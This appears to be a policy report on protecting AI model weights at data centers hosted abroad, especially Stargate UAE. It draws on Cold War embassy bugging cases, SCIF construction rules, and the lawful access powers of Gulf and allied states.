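The first warnings came in 1979, but construction continued until August 1985, when the building was 65% complete. By then, Soviet workers had built the devices into the structure, placing some where steel beams met and turning lengths of reinforcing bar into transmitters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). They had also mixed loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse the scanners. The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel* reported that experts thought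 they would need two to five years just to learn whether they could neutralize the system. The committee recommended demolition.

Searching could not restore trust in the building. *Embassy Moscow* (Hyde, 1990), by the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, gave some of the reasons. The KGB, the Soviet security service, was known to install several independent sets of sensors and might let searchers find a few so that they would stop looking. Removing devices had also begun to weaken the structure. In December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador the plans of the system, but the ambassador told him that people would assume he had kept a quarter of it back.

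The United States eventually removed the top of the building and added four new floors and a penthouse for secret work, leaving the lower floors for public business. The embassy opened in 2000 at a cost of more than $370 million. The original budget for the office building had been $65 million.

Hyde conceded that even a new building, built with every precaution, could not be certified free of hidden devices. He still argued for a new building because it would contain far fewer devices and because later attempts to plant them would be riskier for the Soviets. Similarly, good construction security at a data center lowers the odds of a hidden device, but no inspection of the finished building can make up for poor supervision during construction.

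### Equipment in transit

The typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow show that a host can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the building. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history of the case written for the US National Security Agency (NSA), recounts that an ally warned the Americans in 1983 after finding a Soviet implant in its own embassy's equipment. The next year the NSA replaced the electronic equipment in Moscow and flew about 11 tons of old machines home, where some 25 people searched them. In July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil in an IBM typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and found an implant inside a metal bar. The implant sensed the movements of the typing mechanism and radioed the letters to a listening post.

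The NSA eventually found 16 such typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad. The first had arrived in 1976, about eight years earlier. Soviet intelligence most likely fitted the implants while customs had the machines, and engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do it in half an hour. An American inspected the typewriters in 1978, but he X-rayed only the parts connected with the power supply, where he expected to find any changes, and the early implants ran on batteries. The FBI later could not establish who had used the bugged machines, partly because the State Department destroyed its records every two years. An AI developer should keep the serial number, location and repair history of every server for much longer than that.

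An implant of this kind would be far too slow to steal a model. It stored eight four-bit characters, 32 bits in all, and sent them in one burst, so sending the 4 TB of weights in the earlier example would take a trillion bursts. An encryption key is commonly 256 bits long and would take eight bursts. A host that had already copied an encrypted drive or recorded encrypted traffic could use the key to read it.

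Hidden devices in a data center are most dangerous when they collect small secrets, such as cryptographic keys, that give access to larger ones. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists two such methods among the attacks that defenders neglect. Attackers can alter cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, or they can measure a machine's electrical or radio emissions to work out its keys. A sensor in the wall of a power room might take such measurements for years.

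The NSA's shipment of new equipment to Moscow in 1984 is a good model for protecting deliveries. Its staff took every item apart in the United States, X-rayed it and kept the images for later comparison. They coated some components with a material that would show tampering, and sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not reproduce. The staples on the crates had microscopic marks. Light sensors recorded when anyone opened the trailers, and couriers with security clearances went with the cargo. As far as the NSA knows, the Soviets did not interfere with the equipment.

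The crates also travelled as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs could not inspect. A private company has no such exemption unless the two governments agree on one. Without it, Emirati customs officers could open a crate of servers, and the developer would learn from the seals only that the crate had been opened. The developer would then have to inspect the servers again or send them back, which would cost several million dollars for a rack of the newest chips. A host could make this expensive by opening many crates for ordinary reasons.

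### American rules for secure buildings abroad

American agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence in rooms or buildings called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which must meet Intelligence Community Directive 705. *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains how to build one abroad. The rules do not bind private developers, but they are a useful benchmark because IAPS found that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers.

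Under these specifications, American citizens and firms do the general construction. Americans with secret or top-secret clearances, depending on the country, do the finish work, such as closing and sealing the walls. Construction surveillance technicians watch any uncleared workers. These technicians hold top-secret clearances and know enough about the building trades to notice work that has no legitimate purpose. *ICS 705-1*, the standard behind the specifications, requires them only abroad and only when the builder does not use cleared contractors. Uncleared crews may lay the main utility lines, but a technician must watch the points where the lines cross the perimeter and stay while the crews fill the trenches.

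The rules for materials are meant to keep a host from knowing what to tamper with. Where inspectors cannot check a material fully, cleared Americans may buy it locally, but they have to pick it at random from the shelf, typically from one of three or more suppliers, without warning the seller or revealing what it is for. They should also avoid returning to the same shops. Everything then goes into guarded storage, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers", in the words of SAME's *Creating SCIFs that Secure and Inspire*. Random buying cannot protect AI servers as it does screws and plasterboard, because servers arrive in labelled crates for a well-known customer, so they have to come by secure transport. Under the specifications, an escorted shipment counts as compromised if the escort loses sight of it at any point.

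The host state makes it hard to control who can reach the site. ODNI requires checks on foreign construction workers that include the host country's own police and security files, obtained through liaison. These checks will not expose the host's own agents, and they give the host a list of everyone on the project. How strict the rules are depends on a State Department rating of each country's technical threat. These ratings are classified, so the category that would apply to the UAE is not public.

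When an agency extends a SCIF into space it did not previously control, it has to strip the new area as far as possible before rebuilding it. By that standard, a developer could not turn an ordinary inference hall into a secure training hall just by adding guards and better locks.

### Staff, seals and neighbours during operation

Fewer people have access once the site is running, but those who still do can reach machines that hold model weights. In late 1986, Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow, admitted helping the KGB. The Senate committee, writing while the investigation was still open, noted that the alarms in the secure areas depended on a single guard at the main post. The KGB might have gained access to the whole embassy by recruiting very few people.

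A two-person rule removes that weakness. Nobody enters a data hall or opens a server alone, and neither person can unlock the door without the other. The rule is weak against a host state if both people are its citizens, or if both are foreigners who depend on it for residence permits. So at least one person in each pair should come from the home state, work for the developer and have no family or business in the host country. The host could still recruit that person. The committee recommended limiting guards' tours in Moscow to between six and nine months and giving each guard a lie-detector test at the end of the tour. Short tours leave less time for recruitment but require more people and constant training, and the value of lie detectors is doubtful.

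The committee also wanted Americans to replace the foreign staff of embassies in high-risk countries. The US embassy in Moscow had once employed more than 200 Soviet citizens, while the Soviet Union used only its own citizens for such jobs in Washington. An AI developer that followed this advice would have to fly in cleaners and electricians, and the host might object to losing the jobs. Home-state staff also need vetting. The American Security Project found no federal rule that requires background checks for people with access to US AI data centers, so a developer cannot assume that its American contractors have already run these checks.

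Seals can show that someone has opened a server rack, but ordinary repairs break seals too. If the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE has the same ratio of chips to power as Humain's October expansion, it will hold about 86,000 chips. If 5% of them needed replacing each year, technicians would open machines about a dozen times a day for the chips alone. Each time, someone from the developer would have to check the old seal, watch the work, record the new part and apply a new seal. A pair of technicians who skipped these steps on a busy night could hide an intrusion among the repairs. Failed parts that can store data should never leave the site intact.

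Sharing a building gives people the developer has not chosen physical access to it. In colocation, several companies rent racks in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that more than 90% of public data centers work this way, although they hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Short-term local contractors often replace the servers, and landlords rarely reveal who the other tenants are. Shah and Feldman are mainly concerned about Chinese tenants, but a host's intelligence service could also rent a rack, perhaps through a front company.

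A developer that rents a whole building avoids these neighbours but still has a landlord. The Stargate UAE buildings are large enough that sole tenancy would be realistic. Sole use of the wider campus is less realistic, because G42 expects to keep some of the country's chips for its own use, and several tenants may share substations, cable ducts and gates. The developer should ask for separate ducts and its own gate while the plans can still change.

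### G42's own measures

G42 told Semafor that the security measures at its existing data centers in the UAE meet American export licence conditions and give "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". Most of the measures address the risk that China might obtain chips or computing power, and several would do little against the UAE itself. Whether they bind G42 depends on the agreements between the parties.

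G42 says it uses only hardware made in Western countries, to avoid Chinese backdoors. But an Emirati agent with access to the building could tamper with an American server as easily as with a Chinese one. G42's claim is also hard to check for every component. According to the American Security Project, American technology companies regularly buy circuit boards and optical parts from China, and power and cooling controllers come from a few vendors whose own suppliers are hard to trace.

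The company bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centers, and it screens customers, staff and visitors. The ban makes it harder for China to recruit staff directly, although China could still approach employees of other nationalities. The ban has no effect on recruitment by the UAE, and if G42 does the screening, the host state can influence who works near the servers.

Physically separating the computing equipment from the cameras and cooling systems is more useful. Building systems often have weak software, and separation makes it harder for an attacker who breaks into them to reach the servers. This would work against remote hackers, whether Emirati or Chinese, but would not stop someone with keys to both parts of the building.

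Semafor also reports that the servers' encryption meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. This means the equipment has passed certain tests, but the protection still depends on who holds the keys.

G42's monitoring could help the host state. Sensors throughout its buildings let the company watch for unusual activity, including changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a very large model. An American official worried about a Chinese customer would welcome this, but it also lets G42 follow an American developer's training runs. A developer should ask for the readings to go to its own staff first, and share with G42 only what it needs to keep the building safe.

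G42 has not made clear whether it will apply the same measures at Stargate UAE, where OpenAI and Oracle are to run the machines.

### Whether this can work at a gigawatt

The embassy was one building, and most SCIFs are smaller. Stargate UAE is much larger: Kamel reported a campus of 19.2 square kilometres, with more than 5,000 workers on the first 200 MW. Supervising 5,000 people as closely as the Soviets watched the Americans in Washington would take 1,500 supervisors. At the ratio the Americans used in Moscow, where supervision failed, it would take 125 to 250. If each supervisor cost $300,000 a year, 1,500 would cost $450 million. That is a lot for security, but only about 1% of Epoch AI's $37.9 billion estimate for the full cluster.

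Finding those supervisors would probably be harder than paying them, because they need top-secret clearances and knowledge of the building trades. Replacing the whole workforce with Americans would be harder still, and it would take time. The secure floors in Moscow took two years and eight months to build, while G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in about three years. Applying full SCIF rules across the campus would therefore remove much of the speed that attracts developers to the Gulf.

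Inspectors cannot realistically check some materials. Builders poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete for the first 200 MW, or about 12,500 truckloads at 8 cubic metres each. It is too late to monitor that work, so unless American inspectors were present from the start, which nobody has publicly reported, a developer should assume that the shell could contain hidden devices.

Inspecting the servers is more practical. The 86,000 chips would fill about 1,200 racks, at 72 per rack. If four people took a week to examine each rack before shipment, a team of about 100 could finish in a year. The NSA needed comparable care for a far smaller load, but thousands of the AI developer's machines should be identical, so an extra component would stand out.

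A developer could therefore secure only a smaller area within the campus, much as the Americans did with the upper floors in Moscow. G42 would build the outer shell, the power plant and the chillers. Home-state crews would then fit out the data halls, network rooms and spare-parts store inside their own walls, with as few openings as possible for pipes, cables and people. They would treat everything outside those walls as under the host's control. IAPS notes that security features cost less at the outset than after construction, so the developer would need to agree on this division before the next phase begins. There may still be time to do so for much of the UAE's remaining capacity, which is planned for several sites, most of them not yet under construction. A hall inside a mountain would have few entrances to guard, but inspectors could never see the far side of its walls.

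The host would still have some advantages. Power and cooling lines have to enter the inner area, so the host could put sensors on them. Construction will also continue long after the first halls open, and throughout that time thousands of workers will have a reason to be near running machines.

Staffing the inner area would be manageable. Keeping one post occupied around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness, so two home-state employees in each of ten halls would take about 100 people, plus repair technicians. The employees on duty could escort every visitor and notice a missing drive or a broken seal. They could not keep out Emirati police or soldiers who insisted on entering, but the developer would at least know that its machines were no longer secure.

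## Checking what the host's law can compel

Guards and seals work against people who have no right to enter a site, but an official with a lawful order has that right, and a guard who turns the official away may be committing a crime. A developer therefore needs to know what the host state can legally force each group of people on its access map to do, and whether those people could tell anyone about it.

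### Six questions for any host's law

A lawful access power is a legal power by which a state can compel a company to hand over data, give entry or alter its systems. Six questions show how far such a power reaches into a training site:

- Who can give the order? A minister who must sign each one leaves more of a record than an officer acting alone.
- What can the order demand? Data, encryption keys, entry to the building and changes to equipment are separate powers, and a state may have some without the others.
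- Must a court approve it, and can the recipient appeal?
- Is it secret? If so, a local employee may be unable to warn the developer.
- What happens to staff who refuse?
- Does the law cover private data centers, or only licensed telecom companies?

The developer's lawyers should answer these questions for each company at the site, because the carrier, the local operator and the developer may have different duties.

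### The United Arab Emirates

Article 3 of the UAE's telecommunications law, Federal Decree-Law No. 3 of 2003, gave a three-member committee the power to issue national-security directives to the telecom sector. It is probably no longer in force, so anyone citing it in a contract or risk assessment should check its status first. The version on the government's law portal, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree-Law No. (3) of 2003 Regulating Telecommunications* (2003), still includes the article without noting a repeal. But according to the UAE Ministry of Justice's *Federal Decree Law No. 3 on Organizing the Telecommunications Sector* (2003), a 2008 decree repealed Articles 2 to 5. The telecom regulator has also dropped the committee from the definitions in its own version, TDRA's *Federal Law by Decree No. (3) of 2003* (2003).

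The power itself remains in Article 10(a)(3), which now lets the regulator's board issue general instructions that national security requires, once the Cabinet has approved them. These instructions apply to the telecom sector, mainly the carriers e& and du. Both have just received new 20-year licences, which run until August 2046, according to MEA Tech Watch's *UAE renews e& and du telecom licences through 2046* (2026). "General" instructions also seem poorly suited to gaining access to one particular data hall.

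Other articles are more relevant to the servers. Article 74(2) sets a fine of 50,000 to 1 million dirhams (about $13,600 to $272,000) for anyone who keeps an authorized inspector out of their premises or refuses to submit telecom equipment for testing. It applies to everyone, not just licensed carriers, and the switches and routers in a data hall probably count as telecom equipment. Article 81 bis lets the justice minister give the regulator's employees the powers of criminal investigators. Article 72 bis 2 requires a judicial permit for eavesdropping, but the requirement covers only telephone conversations.

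It is less clear whether a data center's own network needs a licence. The law defines a private network as one that serves a single person or a group under common ownership. At Stargate UAE, G42 may own the machines, Oracle may run them and OpenAI will use them, so the network might not count as private. The developer should get a written answer from the regulator before it signs a lease.

The powers of the State Security Apparatus, the UAE's domestic intelligence service, matter more. They come from Federal Decree-Law No. 2 of 2003, which the government has never published. MENA Rights Group's *The UAE State Security Apparatus* (2022) analyses a copy that an Emirati exile organization obtained. Human Rights Watch (2019) also obtained a copy, and the two accounts agree on the main points. Both groups oppose the agency's conduct, and neither account covers the text of a 2011 amendment. MENA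 Rights Group's *Fifty years since establishment, UAE State Security Apparatus should end widespread abuses* (2024), a statement that Human Rights Watch also signed, calls the leaked text a "draft", so the law's exact wording is uncertain.

Under Article 20 of the leaked text, State Security can set up offices inside companies in which the government has invested. G42 probably qualifies, since the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala is a shareholder. Under Article 19, government bodies must give the agency any files it asks for, which could include customs records, building plans and visa applications for a training site. Articles 24 to 28 allow its officers to search people and their homes and detain suspects. The agency's president can hold a suspect for 60 days, and then for another 30, before bringing them to a prosecutor. The president can also deport foreigners at any time.

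No court has to approve any of this. Human Rights Watch adds that citizens and residents cannot appeal decisions made on state-security grounds, and that many jobs require a security clearance. State Security could therefore block a developer's local hires, or deport the one American on a two-person team.

Neither account describes a specific power to demand encryption keys. The agency may not need one if it can detain a key holder for 90 days. The key holder must be suspected of an offence such as harming the economy or weakening the state's position, but those terms are broad enough to cover a technician who obstructs an investigation.

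Local staff would also take a risk by reporting an order to the developer. Under Article 22 of the 2021 cybercrime law, anyone who uses the internet to send an organization documents or data that may harm the state's interests or reputation faces prison. MENA Rights Group notes that such terms leave the authorities wide discretion. An employee in Abu Dhabi who emailed a copy of a secret order to the developer in San Francisco could well fall under Article 22.

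Even these rules may not apply in wartime. The UAE's martial-law statute, as published by the human-rights organization Alkarama (2016), lets the state suspend some or all of its laws during a war or armed attack. Iran's attacks on the UAE have made such a suspension a realistic possibility.

A developer cannot avoid these powers by setting up its local company in a financial free zone such as Abu Dhabi Global Market. The zones have their own commercial laws and English-language courts, but federal criminal law still applies inside them. Unless a treaty exempts the site, the developer should assume that State Security can lawfully order anyone in the UAE to do anything they are able to do. A legal opinion cannot rule this out while the main law is unpublished.

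### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia regulates data centers more openly. Its main statute, the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Law of Telecommunications and Information Technology*, covers information technology as well as telecoms. Under Article 5, the regulator can require a licence or registration for particular IT services, for possessing IT equipment and for setting up a private network. The law defines a private network as one with no link to a public network, so a training site's network might not count as private if it exchanged data with Texas over a carrier's lines.

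The law also gives the regulator influence over who owns and runs a licensed operator. Under Article 7, a service provider needs approval for a significant change of ownership and a "no-objection statement" for a significant change in its senior management. If the regulator does not answer within 90 days, the company can treat that as approval. A developer that negotiates a right to replace the local operator's managers may therefore need a state body's agreement to use it.

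Separate cloud rules apply to companies that run data centers. Al Tamimi & Company's *CITC’s New Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework in Saudi Arabia* (2018) explains that the original version covered any cloud provider that "owns, operates, or offers access to data centres" if it served customers with a Saudi address. A site that served only an American developer might have fallen outside those rules. The current rules, the *Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations* (2023) issued by the communications regulator, CST, have been in force since October 10, 2023. A developer needs to check whether their scope is the same.

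The National Cybersecurity Authority's 2018 controls bind private companies that own, operate or host critical national infrastructure, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia's Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework 2.0*. That category could come to include a gigawatt campus. The authority's draft controls for cloud companies went further, barring providers from obeying a foreign law that conflicted with Saudi rules on cybersecurity and data, according to the firm's *Saudi Arabia's Draft Cloud Cybersecurity Controls*. Under the draft, a provider ordered to comply with such a law had to notify the Saudi authorities promptly. Providers also had to report every year on their technical ability to read or decrypt customers' data.

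Digital Policy Alert's *Data localisation requirements in Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* dates the adoption of the controls to February 2021. The developer's lawyers should compare the final text with the draft, because these clauses could be very harmful. The host would learn from the annual report which companies were worth pressing for keys, and an American provider could not secretly obey an American order about its Saudi site.

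These rules mostly concern regulators rather than intelligence services. Under Saudi criminal procedure, the public prosecutor, not a judge, decides whether communications can be intercepted.

### Qatar

Qatar's main legal power to compel telecom service providers is Article 59 of Decree Law No. 34 of 2006, which obliges them to meet the security authorities' requirements for maintaining national security, including by developing new functions in their networks. Vodafone, which has run a network in Qatar, and the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote the most detailed public interpretation of the article. The Global Network Initiative (2017), a group that works on privacy in the technology industry, published their interpretation.

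Vodafone's lawyers concluded that security agencies could make a carrier install equipment giving the agencies direct access to its network, "without the communications service provider’s operational control or oversight". The carrier would not know whose data the agencies collected, or when. The lawyers also thought the agencies could use Article 59 to shut down or take control of the network. They found no judicial oversight of any of these powers.

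Article 59 also covers decryption, even if someone other than the carrier applied the encryption. A carrier cannot decrypt traffic without the key, but it could come under pressure to refuse traffic it cannot read. Vodafone believed that offering end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can undo, would break the law. A developer that planned to send encrypted checkpoints out of Qatar would need written permission.

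The analysis dates from May 2017. Zawya's *Qatar telecommunications law amendments aim to strengthen CRA's executive powers* reported that Law No. 17 of 2017 amended the telecommunications law and strengthened the regulator, so Article 59 needs to be checked against the amended text. Its meaning in practice may still be hard to determine, because Qatari courts do not publish their decisions.

A private data center may fall outside Article 59. Companies need a telecom licence when they provide services to the public or run a network for that purpose, according to Pinsent Masons' *Telecoms regulation in Qatar*. A data center that trains models for one developer does neither, although the carrier that connects it needs a licence.

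### The United Kingdom, Australia and India

Allied and partner democracies have strong powers too. In the UK, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister issue a technical capability notice, which orders a telecom operator to build or keep the means of helping with surveillance. It can require the removal of encryption applied by the operator or on its behalf. Under section 255, the recipient needs the minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists. The Act defines "telecommunications operator" to include anyone who controls a communications system in the UK, so the operator of a large data center could easily qualify.

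A notice only creates the ability to help, so agencies still need a warrant to collect data. One kind, the equipment interference warrant, could apply directly to model weights. Under section 99, it authorizes an agency to hack or tamper with a device to obtain communications or "any other information". The grounds include national security and, where it bears on national security, the country's economic well-being. Telecom operators must help carry out the warrant.

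A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the minister's decision to issue a notice or warrant, though in urgent cases a warrant can be issued before approval. Companies can also go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. Apple's dispute with the British government is the best-known test of this system.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted iCloud backups anywhere in the world. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which Apple does not hold the keys. Apple withdrew the setting from the UK later that month rather than build the access, and challenged the order at the tribunal. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August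 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order, this time limited to British users.

Apple had advantages that a developer with a British training site might lack. It could withdraw one feature in one country and continue its business there. A developer would have to stop the run and remove the weights. Amendments passed in 2024 can bar a company, while it contests a notice, from making changes that would reduce its ability to help the authorities. Apple also benefited because the order leaked to newspapers, which allowed the American government to object publicly.

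Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 works in a similar way, with less judicial control. The head of the domestic intelligence agency or of a police force can order a company to give help it can already give. The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval, can order it to build a new capability. No judge approves either kind of order, though the agencies need a warrant to read private content. The Act covers software suppliers and equipment makers as well as carriers. Disclosing an order without authorization carries up to five years in prison. When the Act passed, a company that refused to comply faced a fine of about A$10 million.

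The Australian Act has one limit that the British Act lacks. Under section 317ZG, a notice must not make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products. This would protect a company with millions of customers from having to build in a weakness that affected all of them. It might not help a developer much, since access to one training run at one site would affect nobody else.

India's power is the broadest of the three. Section 69 of the Information Technology Act 2000 covers information stored in "any computer resource", which includes a private data center. The top civil servant in the federal or a state home department normally signs the order, and a committee of officials reviews it later. No judge takes part. Whoever is in charge of the computer must provide access and help with decryption, or face up to seven years in prison. Rules made under the Act in 2009 keep orders confidential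 and limit a company's duty to decrypt to cases where it applied the encryption or controls the key.

### What differs between the hosts

| Host | Who can give the order | Approval by a judge | Does it reach a private data center? | If staff or company refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | State Security; telecom inspectors | No, for State Security | Yes | Up to 90 days' detention, deportation; fines for refusing inspectors |
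| Saudi Arabia | Telecom regulator, cybersecurity authority, prosecutors | Not for interception | Yes, if it counts as a cloud provider or critical infrastructure | Possible loss of licence |
| Qatar | Any state security body | No | Perhaps not, but its carrier is covered | Possible loss of licence |
| UK | A minister | Yes | Probably | A court can order compliance |
| Australia | Agency heads, attorney-general | Not for notices; content needs a warrant | Probably | Large fines |
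| India | Senior officials | No | Yes | Up to seven years in prison |

The main advantage of an allied host is that a company can challenge an order after receiving it. In the UK it can read the statute, argue before a tribunal and expect the government to obey the ruling. Australian and Indian courts can also review what officials do. A company in the UAE cannot even obtain an official copy of the law that governs State Security.

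All these states can still order a company to cooperate in secret, and a judge who reviews the order will not necessarily protect a foreign company's trade secrets. A British commissioner considers whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate for British purposes. If the government convinced the commissioner that a model at a British site posed a grave security risk, the warrant would be lawful. Courts make abuse less likely, but a developer that could not accept any government reading its weights would have to keep them out of the UK as well.

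The British and Indian rules on decryption suggest a useful design, in which the local operator neither applies the encryption nor holds the key. Both sets of rules limit the duty to decrypt according to who did the encrypting or who has the key, so an order to such an operator produces only encrypted data. The state would then have to approach the developer, which would at least learn of the demand.

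### Apple's iCloud in Guizhou

A foreign company can lose that chance by letting a local operator become the legal holder of its data. In February 2018 Apple handed iCloud operations for its mainland Chinese users to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. China's 2017 cybersecurity law had tightened the rules on storing data locally, and foreign companies needed a Chinese partner to run cloud services. Apple also moved the encryption keys for these accounts from the United States to China.

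A 2021 New York Times investigation found that Apple had made GCBD the legal owner of the customers' data, and that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers. American law generally forbids US companies to give the contents of customers' accounts to Chinese authorities, but under the new arrangement the authorities could ask GCBD, which was not an American company. Apple replied that it controlled the keys and had designed the security itself.

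The newspaper found no evidence that the Chinese government had broken into the data, but it did find a change in lawful requests. Apple said it had never handed over the contents of a Chinese user's iCloud account before the law changed. In the following three years, it did so in nine cases.

G42 could end up in a similar position to GCBD. If it owns the chips at Stargate UAE, Emirati officials could order G42 to hand over its own machines, and OpenAI might have no standing to object. A lease could give the developer ownership of everything in the machines' memory and drives, but an Emirati court would have to enforce it. The cases differ, though, because Apple had to accept a local operator to keep selling iCloud in China, while a developer can train elsewhere. OpenAI and Oracle also expect to operate the Abu Dhabi cluster themselves.

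### How far the home state's law reaches

An American company remains under American law when it works abroad. A state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its nationals, including companies, wherever they are. The United States could therefore order Oracle to keep records of a foreign site, cut off a customer or refuse to share data.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this might apply, using public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these were larger and made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total investment, probably an underestimate because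 China publishes little.

The 48% is a rough figure. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and the American share of the rest is about 75%. Their data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf campuses. The dataset covers $360 billion, and Stargate UAE alone, which Epoch AI estimates at $37.9 billion, would add more than a tenth to that total.

The study counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or sold cloud services from it. Stargate UAE would be an American site by that test, even if G42 owned the machines. Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends on whether a government can enforce its order and whether the company cooperates, so a legal claim alone does not guarantee it. They also expect that governments will have to negotiate over sites that both the host and the operator's home state claim.

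### When two states give conflicting orders

Suppose the UAE's State Security orders an Oracle technician in Abu Dhabi to open a server, and the US government orders Oracle to keep it closed. Oracle can obey the US order by forbidding the technician to open it. But the technician lives in the UAE and could go to jail that evening, while the company risks a fine in the US months later. The UAE will probably get the server opened unless the technician is unable to open it alone.

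The result changes if the order concerns a key that only employees in the United States can use. The UAE could still punish the company by seizing equipment or arresting local managers, but that would not get it the key. The developer should make sure that nobody in the host country can carry out the most damaging orders, and be able to prove this to the local authorities. Otherwise an official might not believe a technician who truthfully says they cannot open the machine.

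American courts offer limited help to a company when foreign law forbids it from obeying a US order. In the *Aérospatiale* case (1987), the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not stop an American court from ordering a company to produce evidence. The court weighs several factors, including the importance of the evidence and each country's interests. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must also hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. The Act lets a provider challenge some orders that conflict with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as the UK and Australia do. If the final Saudi rules keep the draft's ban on obeying conflicting foreign orders, a provider there could have to break either Saudi or American law.

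SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, faced this problem with the United States as the host. It kept copies of its messages at a data center in Virginia. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed some of them, and SWIFT complied in secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006. That year Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had breached European privacy rules, but it cleared the company in 2008. Belgian jurisdiction over SWIFT had not kept the data from the host. At the end of 2009 SWIFT stopped sending copies of intra-European messages to Virginia and stored them in the Netherlands and Switzerland instead.

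## Judging whether the host would use its access

The Emirati state can get access to a training site, because its national security adviser controls G42 and State Security can order people in the country to help. Whether it would use that access against an American developer depends on what it wants and what it expects to lose if caught.

A host's intent is harder to judge than its ability and can change faster. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026) describes how Emirati policy on Iran shifted within one year. The government took a hawkish line after the war began, moved to cautious engagement, suspended all trade in August and softened its language again in September. A data center takes about two years to build and may run for a dozen more. Evidence about intent can help a developer estimate the current risk of an attack, but the site's safety should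 not depend on that estimate remaining accurate.

### The UAE's record

The best-documented case is Project Raven, an Emirati hacking programme that Reuters revealed in January 2019. More than a dozen former US intelligence employees worked on it in Abu Dhabi, first for an American contractor and from 2016 for DarkMatter, an Emirati company. According to Reuters, the team broke into the devices of activists, journalists and foreign officials, including the emir of Qatar. A former NSA analyst on the team said she had found Americans among the targets.

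Anwar Gargash, then the UAE's minister of state for foreign affairs, replied that the country had a cyber capability but did not use it against American citizens or friendly states. DarkMatter denied any part in offensive hacking. In 2021 three of the former US staff agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve American criminal charges over their work for an Emirati company.

The second case is ToTok, a free calling app that spread quickly in the UAE, where the state blocks calls on Skype and WhatsApp. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that, according to US officials, the Emirati government was using the app to follow users' conversations and movements. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who examined it for the newspaper, found that it collected contacts, chats and locations through ordinary permissions users had granted. The New Arab's *UAE denies spying on users via popular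 Totok messaging app* reports the telecom regulator's reply that Emirati law strictly prohibits espionage and that approved apps must meet privacy standards. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores. Its makers blamed the removal on "a technical issue", and a co-creator later denied that the app was a spying tool.

ToTok also has a link to G42. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, used to run the app. Their document is mainly about President Trump's financial ties to the UAE, so it has a political purpose.

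The third case involves technology that may have reached China. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence had learned in 2022 that G42 had supplied technology to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, which summarizes the report, says China's military then used the technology, including software for optimizing a missile's flight, to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. It was unclear whether G42 knew about the military use, and the UAE may have broken no law. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that wants the US to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, acknowledges that nobody has confirmed G42's role. In an earlier dispute over a House committee's letter, G42 said it "categorically denies" links to China's government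 and military industry, according to Space War.

No public case shows the UAE stealing technology from an American company that had built a site there, although a successful theft might never have become public. Project Raven and ToTok are good evidence that the state spies on foreigners and residents and uses nominally private companies to do it. The Huawei report is weaker evidence, but it is relevant to where a stolen model might go next.

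A Saudi case is a closer precedent for theft by insiders. In 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with collecting users' data for Saudi officials. One of them, who had looked up thousands of accounts, fled to Saudi Arabia, and a jury convicted the other in 2022. A state that recruited insiders at a training site could obtain much more valuable data than Twitter held.

### What the UAE would lose

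The UAE depends on the United States for its defence. American-made THAAD interceptors have helped stop most of the Iranian missiles and drones aimed at the country. Since February 2026, the US government has notified Congress of possible arms sales to the UAE worth about $8.6 billion, more than half of it for a radar that works with THAAD. The Congressional Research Service judges that no other power could give the UAE as much military help. The two countries have no mutual defence treaty, so the UAE relies partly on American goodwill.

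The UAE also has a lot of money at stake. Emirati officials put the country's investments in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and in 2025 the UAE promised another $1.4 trillion over ten years. Its state funds manage about $3.1 trillion in all. Washington could freeze some of this money, but that would frighten other foreign investors, so it probably would not do so over a theft it could not prove. A threat to cut off American chips would be more believable, even though a July 2026 export rule has made it easier for Emirati companies to buy them.

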